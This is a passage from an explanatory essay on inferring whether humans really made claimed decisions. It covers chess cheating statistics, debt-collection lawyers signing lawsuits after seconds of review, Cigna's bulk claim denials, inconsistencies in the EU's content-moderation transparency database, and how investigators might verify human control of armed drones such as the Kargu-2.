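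Critics of the system thought a normal result was little evidence that a player had not cheated. Grandmaster Fabiano Caruana said he knew of a cheat whom Regan's test had missed, and Regan conceded that the test was "not so sensitive". Oxera points out that a top player may need help at only one or two moments in a game.

The statistics were evidence against regular, substantial help in Niemann's in-person games, but they could not show whether he had help with one move against Carlsen. Regan usually needs at least four games to find a pattern, and a strong player can match the engine on every move of a single game without cheating. For that narrower accusation, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, so the result was little evidence either way. The legal dispute ended in 2023 without a trial.

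### What online platforms can add

Besides the moves, chess websites record how long a player takes over each one and whether the player switches to another window, which may contain an engine. People usually reply quickly when the move is obvious and slowly when it is hard. Someone who takes eight seconds over every move may be copying the moves from another screen.

Regan shows how to combine this evidence with the quality of the moves. If the two z-scores are independent and deserve equal weight, the overall score is their sum divided by √2. A player with 3.5 on each would have

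z = (3.5 + 3.5) / √2 ≈ 4.95

Two results that would not justify an accusation separately almost reach the in-person threshold when combined, and are well above the online one. According to 4NCL, websites rarely acted against its players when Regan's z-score was below 3.5, but the websites' own data could raise a 3.5 to the equivalent of a 5 or 6.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two scores are independent. A player who has studied an opening at home will play it both quickly and accurately, so honest play can raise both scores at once. If their correlation is 0.5, the divisor becomes √3 and the combined score is 4.04. About one honest player in 37,000 would reach that, compared with one in 2.7 million for the 4.95 calculated under independence. An observer who combines evidence from a rival's fast replies and unusually consistent decisions has to make the same correction,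 and may have no honest sample from which to estimate the correlation.

### Accusations and prevention under current rules

FIDE also regulates accusers. Under the 2024 rules, a complaint based only on the assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating counts as manifestly unfounded. In July 2026 FIDE announced that its ethics commission had banned former world champion Vladimir Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over a series of public statements about other players. The commission ruled that suspicions of cheating must go through confidential procedures with appropriate evidence. It could not assess Kramnik's statistical method because he had not fully disclosed it.

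Anyone who plays thousands of games will have some remarkable streaks, and an innocent one can lead to an accusation. In an earlier case, in 2023, Kramnik suggested that Hikaru Nakamura's score of 45.5 points from 46 online games was too improbable to be honest. Chess.com produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating.

Tournaments also try to prevent help from reaching the player. Serbia Chess' *Fair Play Measures World Amateur 2025* (2025) tells players to expect scans before, during and after their games, and statistical screening of every game. The organisers delay the broadcast by 15 minutes, so an accomplice following the game online will usually see a position too late to suggest a move.

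## Debt-collection lawsuits: when one lawyer signs too many

Some American law firms have been accused of using software and clerks to prepare lawsuits over unpaid credit card bills, then presenting the suits as a lawyer's work by having a lawyer sign them. Courts have had to decide whether the lawyer made a real decision to sue or reviewed the suit in name only. Much of the evidence concerns how many suits a lawyer signs in a given time, because a lawyer who signs enough of them cannot have read them all.

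### What a lawyer's signature implies

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a federal law, forbids debt collectors to mislead people, for example by falsely implying that a message comes from a lawyer. Courts have concluded that a letter sent under a lawyer's name is misleading unless a lawyer took a real part in the case, a rule known as *meaningful attorney involvement*. Judge McNulty traces the rule's history in the 2014 federal ruling *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*.

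In a 1993 case, a company sent about a million collection letters a year for a magazine publisher, each with a copy of a lawyer's signature. The lawyer had approved the wording and the computer procedure but had not reviewed the individual files, and the court found the letters misleading. In a 2002 case, the lawyer had looked at the data on nearly every debtor, perhaps for a few seconds each, and also lost. The same court had explained in 1996 that a lawyer's name matters because a debtor who hears from a lawyer knows the stakes have risen.

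The rule requires no minimum amount of human work. In a later ruling, *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (McNulty, 2017), the same judge said that a debtor has a right to the truth about whether a lawyer reviewed the case, but no right to the review itself. A collector that never claimed that a lawyer was involved could therefore automate everything without breaking this rule. The lenders' agreement is stricter, because a lender that automated its refusals would break it even if it admitted doing so.

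It is unclear how long a real review takes, and one appeals court declined to set a minimum. In 2009 a New York judge held that a lawyer must at least read the credit card agreement and the creditor's own file before suing, and that the debtor's name, address and balance are not enough. Still, some reviews are far shorter than any plausible minimum.

### 138,000 suits in two years

In July 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm. According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2014), the firm sued about 162,000 people in the state in 2009 and 2010, and had one lawyer sign about 85% of the suits, or about 1,300 a week.

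A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so a lawyer who did nothing else would have had less than two minutes for each suit. The table compares this with other ways of sharing the work. According to the CFPB, the firm had between 8 and 16 lawyers at any one time, alongside hundreds of other staff.

| Who reviews the suits | Suits a week | Average time available for each |
|---|---|---|
| The signing lawyer, 40 hours a week | 1,300 | 1.8 minutes |
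| The signing lawyer, day and night without a break | 1,300 | 7.8 minutes |
| 8 lawyers, 40 hours a week each | 1,560 | 12 minutes |
| 16 lawyers, 40 hours a week each | 1,560 | 25 minutes |

The signatures were in public court files, so a competitor or a journalist could have made the same inference without the firm's help. Counting them across Georgia's courts would have been tedious, but it would have required no legal powers and no knowledge of the firm's software. (A later section, on monitoring an agreement, gives a general formula for this kind of calculation.)

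The first row is the right one for deciding whether the signature was misleading, because the New York judge had also held that a colleague's review cannot replace the signer's own. A rival who wanted to know whether anybody had reviewed the suits would also have to consider the last two rows. Twenty-five minutes might be enough for a simple debt, though these lawyers presumably had other work to do.

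These times are upper limits, and the real reviews may have been much shorter. The CFPB alleged that support staff used an automated system to help choose whom to sue and draft the suits, then delivered them to the lawyers in mail buckets. The firm expected its lawyers to spend no more than a minute on each, checking spelling and grammar. The court files would not have shown any of this.

Another clue in the files was that the firm often dropped suits when people contested them. It dismissed more than 40,000 suits after serving them, roughly one in nine, and people who hired a lawyer were almost four times more likely to have their case dismissed. The CFPB believed that the firm often could not substantiate its claims. That would fit a firm that sued without reviewing its files, but a firm that had read every file might also drop a small claim once fighting it cost more than the debt.

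According to the CFPB, the court refused to dismiss the case in July 2015, holding that lawyers must meaningfully review the facts before they sue. The parties then settled, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016) required the firm and its partners to pay a $3.1 million penalty, but they neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

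The order also requires the lawyer responsible for each suit to log in to the debtor's account before filing, through software that records the access. Before filing, the lawyer must also read original documents about the debt, check that the debt is not too old to sue over, and certify that the suit complies with the order. The log makes it much easier to catch a lawyer who never opens the files. It is weaker evidence that the lawyer reads them, since a lawyer can open a file without reading it.

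In a later, similar case, the CFPB accused a New York firm of relying on automation, support staff and cursory review to file more than 99,000 suits between 2014 and 2016. The case ended in an agreed judgment in January 2023, as Orrick's *District Court issues judgment against debt-collection law firm* (2023) reports.

### Four seconds on one file

The best record of what a lawyer actually did comes from a case about a single debt. Midland Funding, a company that buys unpaid debts, hired the New Jersey law firm Pressler and Pressler to collect $8,021.57 from Daniel Bock. The firm sued him in October 2011. Bock settled for $3,000 but also sued the firm for implying that a lawyer had reviewed his case.

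Bock began by alleging that Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who signed the suit, signed so many that he was physically unable to have read this one, or at least very unlikely to have. The firm then had to disclose how it worked. Its own software and an outside company's software screened out people who were dead or bankrupt, among others. Staff who were not lawyers checked the remaining cases and produced the suits. Gulko saw each suit on one screen and a summary of the data on another. If they matched and he saw no warnings, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his signature and sent the suit for filing.

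On 20 October 2011, Gulko reviewed 673 suits, approved 663 and rejected 10. The firm's computer records show that he had Bock's file open for four seconds.

An observer who knew only that Gulko signed 673 suits that day would have calculated that he had an average of at most 43 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. That would have been enough to cast doubt on the review, but it is more than ten times the four seconds he spent on Bock's file. At that rate, he would have finished all 673 in 45 minutes.

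The internal records supported Bock's inference, a check that was not available for the German filling stations. But one case that ended in a judgment cannot show how often such suspicions are wrong. The 98.5% approval rate is also weaker evidence of careless review than it looks, because earlier checks had removed many of the bad cases and a careful lawyer might have approved nearly all the rest.

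McNulty ruled for Bock in June 2014. He saw nothing wrong with automating the preparation of lawsuits. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree about how much review is enough, but held that a four-second scan was too little. Under his test, a lawyer who signs a suit must have drafted or carefully reviewed it, and made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it.

Another piece of evidence was that nobody at the firm had read Bock's credit card agreement or the document that transferred his debt to Midland, although the suit stated that Midland owned the debt. McNulty added that he might have given the four seconds less weight if Gulko had learned the contents of those documents some other way. A very short review can follow a decision that someone has already made properly, as with the loan officer who decides on Monday what will happen if a payment fails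 on Friday.

The firm appealed. The CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission, another regulator, filed a joint brief supporting Bock, which CFPB's *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* summarises. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm to sue in federal court, and that a violation of a law's procedures is not enough by itself. In July 2016 the appeals court sent the case back for McNulty to decide whether Bock had suffered such a harm (Rendell, 2016, *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*). It did not decide whether four seconds was enough.

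The firm argued that Bock had not been harmed, since he did not deny owing the money. In May 2017 McNulty held that the false implication was itself a concrete harm, and restored the judgment. Bock received $1,000 in damages, the most the law allows without proof of a financial loss. The effect on other collection firms was probably larger. According to the trade publication insideARM, collection lawyers everywhere had by then read the Hanna settlement documents and those from a separate settlement between Pressler and the CFPB, and firms had already changed their practices.

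### 4.2 million letters without individual review

The CFPB lost a case against Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio law firm, in which no lawyer had looked at most of the files. The firm sent 4.2 million letters demanding payment between July 2011 and October 2017, or about 12,800 a week. Its consumer collections department had 20 to 25 lawyers at the time of the trial, so they would have had less than five minutes for each letter even if they had done nothing else.

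An outsider who made that calculation would have been right to doubt that lawyers were reviewing every account. The firm agreed that it did not require them to, and that they formed no professional judgement about a debt before the letter went out. The question at trial was whether the lawyers were meaningfully involved in some other way, and the judge in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A*, Nugent (2018), found that they were.

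The work the firm's lawyers did before any letter went out persuaded him. They investigated new clients, obtained guarantees that the debts were valid, and examined samples of the account documents. They wrote the letter template and chose the criteria that software used to exclude people who should not get a letter. They also wrote and enforced hundreds of policies, and the firm carried out regular audits.

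The lawyer in the 1993 case had also approved a template and a procedure, and lost. Weltman's lawyers did considerably more, but the letters were also different. The earlier letters had an individual lawyer's signature. Weltman's, which Nugent considered truthful, had the firm's name and the words "Attorneys at Law", but no individual's signature, no statement that a lawyer had reviewed the account and no mention of legal action.

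The ruling is also easier to reconcile with Bock's case than it appears from the numbers, because Weltman required a lawyer to review an account before suing. Its letters implied less human involvement than a signed lawsuit does, so they could be accurate with less of it.

An advisory jury, whose answers did not bind Judge Nugent, agreed that the CFPB had not proved a lack of involvement but found the letters misleading anyway. The CFPB's expert, a marketing professor, had shown versions of the letter to 634 people. Of those who saw the real one, 40% thought a lawyer had reviewed the account, compared with 20% of those who saw a version that described the firm as "collection services". Nugent did not find the expert credible and objected that the survey never defined "reviewed". The expert also testified that he had been "meaningfully involved" in conducting the survey because he supervised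 the people who recruited the participants and did the initial interviews, and Weltman's lawyers could have described their own role in much the same way.

A lender in Weltman's position would be breaking its promise. Its people would have written good rules and audited the results, but nobody would have decided whether to refuse any particular applicant.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The same dispute has reached health insurance. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an article by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. It drew on internal documents and interviews with former executives. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. The doctors reportedly spent an average of about 1.2 seconds on each claim.

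That average may overstate how much attention each claim received. Patients suing Cigna allege that its PxDx software produced batches of denials, which doctors then rubber-stamped (*Joint Scheduling Report*, 2025). If a doctor took one minute to approve a batch of 50 denials, the average would be 1.2 seconds per claim, even if the doctor looked at none of them. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law.

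The patients could see their own denials but not how Cigna had reached them. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that, after Cigna submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors, the judge accepted its argument that three of the patients had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Even if software makes most of a company's denials, a single denial is poor evidence of how the company made it.

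Two claims survived for other patients, one for breach of Cigna's duties to plan members and one under California's unfair competition law. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that another patient left the case on 12 August 2026. The two remaining named plaintiffs hope to represent a larger class of patients.

The courts had not decided by late August 2026 whether the doctors' review was adequate. The two sides were still gathering evidence, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides asked the judge to extend the patients' deadline to apply for class status to 29 October 2026. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases are sharing witnesses.

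### What a count can establish

A count of decisions can rule out careful review of every case if the observer knows how many people were available and over what period. Without those figures, even a large count may mean little. Pressler's lawyers cited a 2013 Maryland case in which one lawyer was responsible for about 11,668 other collection suits. The judge dismissed the claim because it included too little detail about what the lawyer did and how the firm reviewed its cases. The lawyer would have had about 1.7 hours for each suit if the work was spread over ten years of 50 working weeks, but only about ten minutes if it was done in a single year.

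A modest number of signatures per lawyer does not show that the lawyers reviewed the suits. If the Hanna firm had divided the signatures equally among 16 lawyers, each would have appeared to have 25 minutes per suit, even if they all still signed after one minute. Spreading the signatures would have taken the firm almost no effort.

A count of signatures also can't show whether anyone checked a sample, because the court files would contain the same number either way. Suppose a lawyer receives 1,300 suits a week, picks 13 at random and spends half an hour on each, for a total of six and a half hours. If 5% of the suits contain a serious error, the lawyer has about a 49% chance of finding at least one in the first week, and a 93% chance within four weeks. A lawyer who then corrects the software could prevent more mistakes than one who glances at all 1,300 suits.

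If the lenders' agreement requires a person to decide every refusal, a rival may catch a flagrant breach by comparing the number of refusals with the number of loan officers. That comparison is useless if people need only write the rules and check a sample, and the rival would need records of the checks instead.

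## Social media moderation in the EU: declared human decisions against their timing

Unlike a law firm filing a lawsuit, a social media company in the European Union must declare whether software made the decision each time it removes a post. The Digital Services Act, an EU law of 2022, requires online platforms to explain each moderation decision to the affected user and file a record of it in a public database. The record includes this declaration and two dates. Outsiders can therefore compare what a platform declares about human involvement with how quickly it acts and how many decisions it makes.

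### What each record contains

The database opened in September 2023. Three years later, the European Commission, which runs it, counted 3.8 billion records from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Four fields matter here:

- **Automated detection** (yes or no): whether software found the content.
- **Automated decision** (not, partially or fully): whether software decided what to do about it.
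- **Content date:** when the user posted the content.
- **Application date:** when the platform acted on it.

The delay is the time between the two dates. It is a poor measure of response latency because it starts when the user posts, not when somebody complains. If a moderator removes a three-year-old photo one minute after a complaint, the delay is three years.

The dates are also coarse. The sample record in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, a technical guide for platforms, gives the day but not the hour. Here are two invented posts:

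| Posted | Removed | Real delay | Delay in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 00:05 | Monday, 23:50 | 23 hours 45 minutes | 0 days |
| Monday, 23:58 | Tuesday, 00:01 | 3 minutes | 1 day |

A delay of zero days therefore leaves plenty of time for a person to read the post. Learning anything from such dates requires many records.

### X: no automation and no delay

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the summary reports that the same platforms have to publish. The records and reports covered periods that only partly overlapped, but some differences were far too large for that to explain.

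| | Database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| X | No automation in any record | Automated means in 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions; 99% partially automated | 94% of removals automatic |
| Instagram | No fully automated decisions; 93% partially automated | 98% of removals automatic |
| TikTok | 95% of removals automatic | 45% of removals automatic |

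X also gave every decision a delay of zero days. The researchers find this very implausible for a platform that claims to use only people. It would be almost as strange for software. If posts arrive evenly through the day and the platform takes *m* minutes to act on each, the chance that midnight falls in between is *m* / 1,440. X filed about 466,400 records. Even if it had needed only one minute for each, the expected number with a delay of one day would be

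466,400 × 1 / 1,440 ≈ 324

X's entries showed no delay. Software that blocked posts as users uploaded them could produce this result, as could a program that copied one date into both fields. The second explanation seems more likely. If it is right, X's entries are unreliable, and the zeros can't be used to infer how fast X acted or who made the decisions.

The contradiction with X's own report is better evidence, but it too could have another explanation. X counted about 2.05 million actions in the 54 days its report covered, far more than it filed in 100 days. It marked all the records it filed as concerning illegal content, while most of the other platforms almost always cited their own rules. People may have handled the illegal posts, while software handled the actions that X never filed. X would then have broken the law by leaving records out, but it would not have lied about automation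 in the ones it filed.

The volume of X's records fits that explanation. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) includes a table showing that X had declared 2,496 moderators, so the records amount to about two decisions a day for each. But the explanation makes the zero delays even less credible, because someone would have had to notice and report each post, and a moderator would have had to act on it, all on the day it appeared. X also labelled 99.8% of the content as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, which does not match the violations in its report.

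### YouTube and Meta: how many decisions did people make?

YouTube's records for 5 October 2023 include 732,400 decisions, compared with a daily median of 112,800. Almost all of them disabled ads, and YouTube marked them as non-automated. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible too. Three days in December each had more than 1.25 million decisions, most of them listed as non-automated decisions on content that was detected automatically.

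The limit on how many cases a person can review is less decisive here than it was against the debt-collection lawyers. YouTube had declared 1,974 moderators. If all of them had spent an eight-hour day only on these ads, each would have had to judge 371, at 78 seconds per ad. That is very unlikely but not impossible, and YouTube may have had other staff for ads.

A person could also have made one decision that covered thousands of ads. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar peak on 30 September 2024, when YouTube acted against a surge of ads that abused its advertising network. YouTube marked those decisions as manual, unlike its decisions on ordinary days. An employee might have judged a group of advertisers to be fraudulent and told the software to disable everything they had posted. The database would then contain hundreds of thousands of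 "non-automated" decisions, even though the employee had looked at only a few ads.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, presents a different problem, because the label "partially automated" is very broad. Meta reports that its software typically removes a post when it is confident enough that the post breaks the rules, and that people check the software's accuracy. Trujillo and colleagues argue that at least some of these decisions were fully automated, since nobody took part in the removal itself. Meta may have reasoned that the checks made every decision partly human.

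The two platforms together filed about 872,000 records a day, and Meta had declared 1,362 moderators. If those moderators had worked eight hours every day, they would have had about 45 seconds for each decision. It is hard to believe that people examined most of these cases, but "partially automated" does not require that they did. A platform can defend a declaration this vague against almost any evidence from timing or volume.

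### LinkedIn's weekends

LinkedIn's records look more like the work of people with office hours. The number of decisions fell sharply at weekends and over the winter holidays. To measure a weekly cycle, statisticians remove the long-term trend from the daily counts and split what is left into a repeating weekly pattern *S* and an irregular remainder *R*. The usual measure of strength is

strength = 1 − Var(*R*) / Var(*S* + *R*)

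where Var is the variance. It is 0 if the days of the week make no difference and 1 if they explain everything. LinkedIn scored 0.73, almost double the next platform. It had marked only 21% of its decisions as automated, so its declaration and its timing agree.

The weekly cycle could also come from LinkedIn's users, just as the night-time dips in some AI web traffic came from sleeping customers. People mostly use LinkedIn at work, so they post less at weekends, and even automated moderation would have less to remove. Trujillo and colleagues think both causes contribute.

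The weekly pattern of decisions may help to show whether it follows moderators' working hours or users' habits. Suppose that 100 posts break the rules every day, including weekends, and that moderators work from Monday to Friday and clear everything waiting for them. They would make 300 decisions on Monday, 100 on each of the next four days and none at the weekend. If instead users posted only on weekdays and software moderated every day, there would be no weekend backlog to cause a Monday peak. LinkedIn's peaks usually came in the middle of the week, which fits users' habits slightly better, although moderators with a fixed daily capacity would not produce a Monday peak either.

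A better test would compare how long posts from different days wait for a decision. If people do the reviewing, posts from Friday evening should often wait until Monday, while similar posts from Tuesday evening should be reviewed sooner. If software does it, the waits should be about the same. The database has the two dates needed for this, and the result would not depend on how much users post at weekends.

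### Faster decisions where software does the detecting

Papaevangelou and Votta studied 439 million records from the first four months and found that greater automation was associated with shorter delays. For each country or group of countries, they plotted the median delay on TikTok and YouTube against the share of content that software had detected. For TikTok decisions that applied only to France, people had detected more of the content, and the median delay was over 30 days. YouTube's median sometimes exceeded 100 days, with the longest delays where people reviewed the content. The researchers call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. They left X out of this comparison because they consider its data unreliable.

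The link is weak evidence about any single decision. Content that software misses may stay up for weeks before a user reports it, so a moderator may not see it until much of the delay has passed. Platforms also tend to assign the harder cases to people. The comparison also relies on the platforms' own labels, which an outsider would want to check.

A long delay can wrongly suggest human review. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that Pinterest's median delay was 372 days in the second half of 2025, yet Pinterest's own report describes very high levels of full automation. Software that searches old images for newly banned content would produce delays like these without anyone looking at the images.

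### The contradictions persisted

Tessa and colleagues examined 1.58 billion records from March to October 2024. In the last 100 days of that period, X still marked 99% of its decisions as manual and reported zero delay. The researchers found no statistically significant change from the first 100 days.

New EU rules then required platforms to publish their summary reports in a common format from the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compared the first of these reports with 630 million records from the same six months. X still marked nearly all its decisions as non-automated and made on the day of posting. Facebook and Instagram still had no fully automated decisions, and LinkedIn still had its weekly cycle.

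The common format also made missing records easier to spot. X reported 20.87 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but it filed only about 220,000 records of any kind, all for illegal content. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million such actions and filed records for 150,000 of them, so the weekly cycle in its records reflects only a small part of its moderation. A company that filed records only for decisions made by people would look much less automated than it was, even if every record were true.

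YouTube's ads allow a cleaner comparison because the totals nearly match, with 48.98 million own-initiative actions in the database and 48.25 million in the report. The automated shares still differ greatly. The researchers found a Cohen's *h* of 1.5, on a scale from 0 for equal shares to about 3.14 for the largest possible difference. Shares of 31% and 95%, for example, would give that figure. Missing records cannot explain much of the gap, so YouTube must have classified many of the same actions differently in the database and the report.

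For Facebook, the gap almost disappeared when the researchers counted partially automated decisions as automated. This supports the view that Meta's contradiction is mainly about what "partially automated" means.

### Audits and enforcement

The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, reviewed the first round of audits and found that X's auditor had judged the platform compliant with the duty to file records. The auditor's summary, in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), bases this judgement on X's process for submitting records and keeping personal data out of them, and does not mention whether the entries about automation were true. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors gave no verdict on this duty because the Commission was already investigating.

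According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission constantly monitors the quality of the database and runs consistency checks. A simple check would detect a platform whose delays are all zero.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening proceedings (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). *DSA enforcement decision against X and TikTok commitments good news for consumers* (2025), a statement by the European consumer group BEUC, lists the grounds as deceptive design, opaque advertising and barriers to researchers. None concerned the moderation records. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any platform for a false entry about automation.

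### Carelessness or concealment

Wrong entries can be honest mistakes. Snapchat credited a few hundred reports to "trusted flaggers", the EU's term for officially approved organisations that report illegal content, before any country had approved one. Snapchat had its own programme with the same name. On a single day in May 2024, TikTok filed more than 12,000 records that dated the removal of content before its posting, an error that benefits nobody.

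TikTok declared far more automation in the database than in its report, the opposite of what a company hiding its automation would do. X declared less automation in the database, but it published the contradicting figures itself. Trujillo and colleagues gave X's 2025 report 4.67 out of 5 for quality, the joint highest score, and its database records 1, the lowest. They suspect that separate teams prepare the two. Tessa and colleagues do not rule out that platforms deliberately omit details to keep their practices opaque.

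All eight platforms had substantial inconsistencies between their records and reports in late 2025. If careless companies contradict themselves about as often as dishonest ones do, the likelihood ratio for dishonesty is close to 1. A contradiction is then strong evidence that an entry is wrong but little evidence of the motive. A lender that found similar errors in its rival's records would have good reason to ask for an explanation, but not yet to accuse the rival of cheating.

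### What a compulsory record adds

Without the database, X would have published only totals, and nobody could have compared them with its account of individual decisions. Papaevangelou and Votta argue that the database revealed X's inconsistency and that the Commission can now use it against the company. EU law generally allows platforms to automate moderation, so a regulator could do little about the automation itself but could act on a false declaration about it.

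A false record is also harder to maintain than silence, because it has to agree with the dates, the volume, the number of moderators and the company's other reports. But a platform that knew about these tests could easily pass some of them. For example, X could make its claim to use only people look more believable by replacing its zeros with random delays of a few days.

The public records do not identify the post, so outsiders cannot check the dates directly, but users know when they posted and when the post disappeared. If X removed a month-old post as illegal, its author would have evidence that either the recorded delay was wrong or X had not filed the decision. If the database recorded times to the second instead of only the day, it would also show whether a moderator supposedly made fifty decisions at once, or whether decisions kept coming at the same rate through the night.

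## Autonomous weapons: whether a person chose the target

More than 100 states have called for a binding treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's decision, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024). A state that signed one would face the lenders' problem. A rival would gain by cheating, because a machine can fire sooner than a person at a remote console.

### One drone, two modes

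An armed drone has a *human in the loop* if a person selects the target and orders the attack. It has a *human on the loop* if the drone selects and attacks targets itself while a person supervises and can override it, like a loan officer who has an hour to veto an automated refusal. The same drone could, with different software, attack with nobody in either role.

Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy may even be a single setting on a drone that a person normally controls. A camera and a chip that help the drone hit a target its operator has chosen could also help it find a target itself. Arms inspectors usually look for signs of production, such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium. This is much less useful here, because building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills. Hobbyists, for example, have built paintball guns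 that pick their own targets.

Inspecting the software would not solve the problem either. Altmann expects armed forces to refuse inspection, and a state that agreed could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Kallenborn therefore proposes checking how a state has used its weapons and punishing violations. He expects this to discourage the worst uses but not to prevent all of them.

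### What an attack can reveal

Reaction speed is one possible sign of whether a person chose the target. Altmann estimates that remote control adds seconds of communication delay and perhaps minutes for the operator to think, while an autonomous weapon could react within seconds or less. Kallenborn suggests that suitable sensors might record the difference.

The observer also has to know what the drone reacted to, which was a problem on the stock exchanges too. If a drone hits a lorry two seconds after the lorry drives out of a wood, the drone may have found it by itself, or the operator may have been watching the lorry through the trees for ten minutes. Some very fast reactions would also be legal, since Altmann would exempt close-range defences such as the American Phalanx gun, which has an automatic mode for threats that arrive too quickly for people to handle.

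Another sign is the number of drones. Kallenborn considers it unlikely that a separate person controls each drone when hundreds attack together. But the size of an attack is better evidence that software flew the drones than that it chose the targets, because choosing a target can take a person much less time than flying a drone to it. Suppose that 300 drones hit 300 separate targets within ten minutes. If each drone needs a pilot for the whole flight, the attacker needs 300 pilots. If the drones fly themselves and a person spends 30 seconds choosing each target, 15 people can choose all the targets in those ten minutes.

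The attacker could also have programmed each drone to follow a fixed satellite-navigation route to a place a person had chosen. Kallenborn notes that supporters of arms control have shown little concern about this kind of automation. He suggests looking for drones that adapt to events, since a drone on a fixed route would stay on it even if its target drove away.

A drone can also adapt without choosing a target, because an operator may have redirected it or its navigation software may have steered around an obstacle. Adaptation is stronger evidence when many drones adapt separately. Altmann's version of the test counts the independent groups within a swarm. One operator could redirect 100 drones that all turn together, but 100 drones that respond separately to separate events would need far more people. The observer still has to guess how many operators the attacker has, whereas outsiders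 could look up how many moderators YouTube had declared.

Wreckage is the most promising source because it does not depend on seeing the attack. Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones and lost a great many of them. Kallenborn argues that a drone with no means of receiving commands probably operated autonomously, and that a drone without a chip designed for AI probably could not have. Finding such a chip proves little, because it may only have guided the final approach to a target that a person had selected. The two clues give four combinations:

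| | AI chip | No AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Receiver** | Remote control, autonomous attack or a mixture | Probably remote control |
| **No receiver** | Software found the target, or recognised one that a person chose before launch | A fixed destination, or a simple sensor |

Both of Kallenborn's rules have exceptions, which appear in the bottom row. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no receiver, although a person chose its target. Investigators also have to rule out a cable, since operators in Ukraine steer some drones through a thin optical fibre instead of by radio. A weapon can also find its own targets without an AI chip. The Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives onto any air-defence radar it detects. The Verge explains this in an article that Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for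 the International Committee of the Red Cross.

The top left combination is the hardest to interpret, and it describes any drone that its owner can switch between modes. Flight logs and video from the wreck might settle whether a person chose the target, if they show a command arriving just before the attack. But advanced military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Kallenborn's essay draws on *Sherlock Drone*, a longer article by Kallenborn and Plichta in the journal of RUSI, a British defence think tank. *Sherlock Drone* presents drone forensics as an emerging method for police work and for national and global security.

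### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known accusation comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020, forces loyal to the UN-backed government began an offensive, with Turkish help, against Khalifa Haftar's troops. Their weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives and dives at its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself by recognising objects in its camera's view.

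A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

News reports treated this as possibly the first time a machine had hunted people on its own. The panel was less definite. The word "or" leaves open which weapon made any particular attack, and a drone programmed to work without a connection may still have had one. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. The Observer's *Was artificial intelligence drone deployed to kill in Libya* describes "swarm attacks", which the panel's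 two paragraphs on these weapons do not mention.

The panel also had little reason to find out who had chosen the targets. One of its tasks was to investigate breaches of an arms embargo, and it listed Turkey's delivery of the Kargu-2 as a breach. The delivery broke the embargo whichever mode the drones were in.

It is unclear what evidence the panel had. Trimble's Aviation Week article, *UN*, reports that a footnote attributes the claim to a single confidential source. In the published report, that footnote comes at the end of the paragraph, after a sentence about the jamming of Haftar's own drones, so it may cover the whole paragraph or have nothing to do with the Kargu-2.

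Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence-industry agency, denied the accusation. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order and that a person controls the drone's route to the target. He also said that Turkey had the technology to field an autonomous version. The manufacturer, STM, also issued a denial, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But Trimble writes that the Libyan government's units deployed the drones. If so, Turkey's procedures are weak evidence of what happened, because the Libyans may not have followed them.

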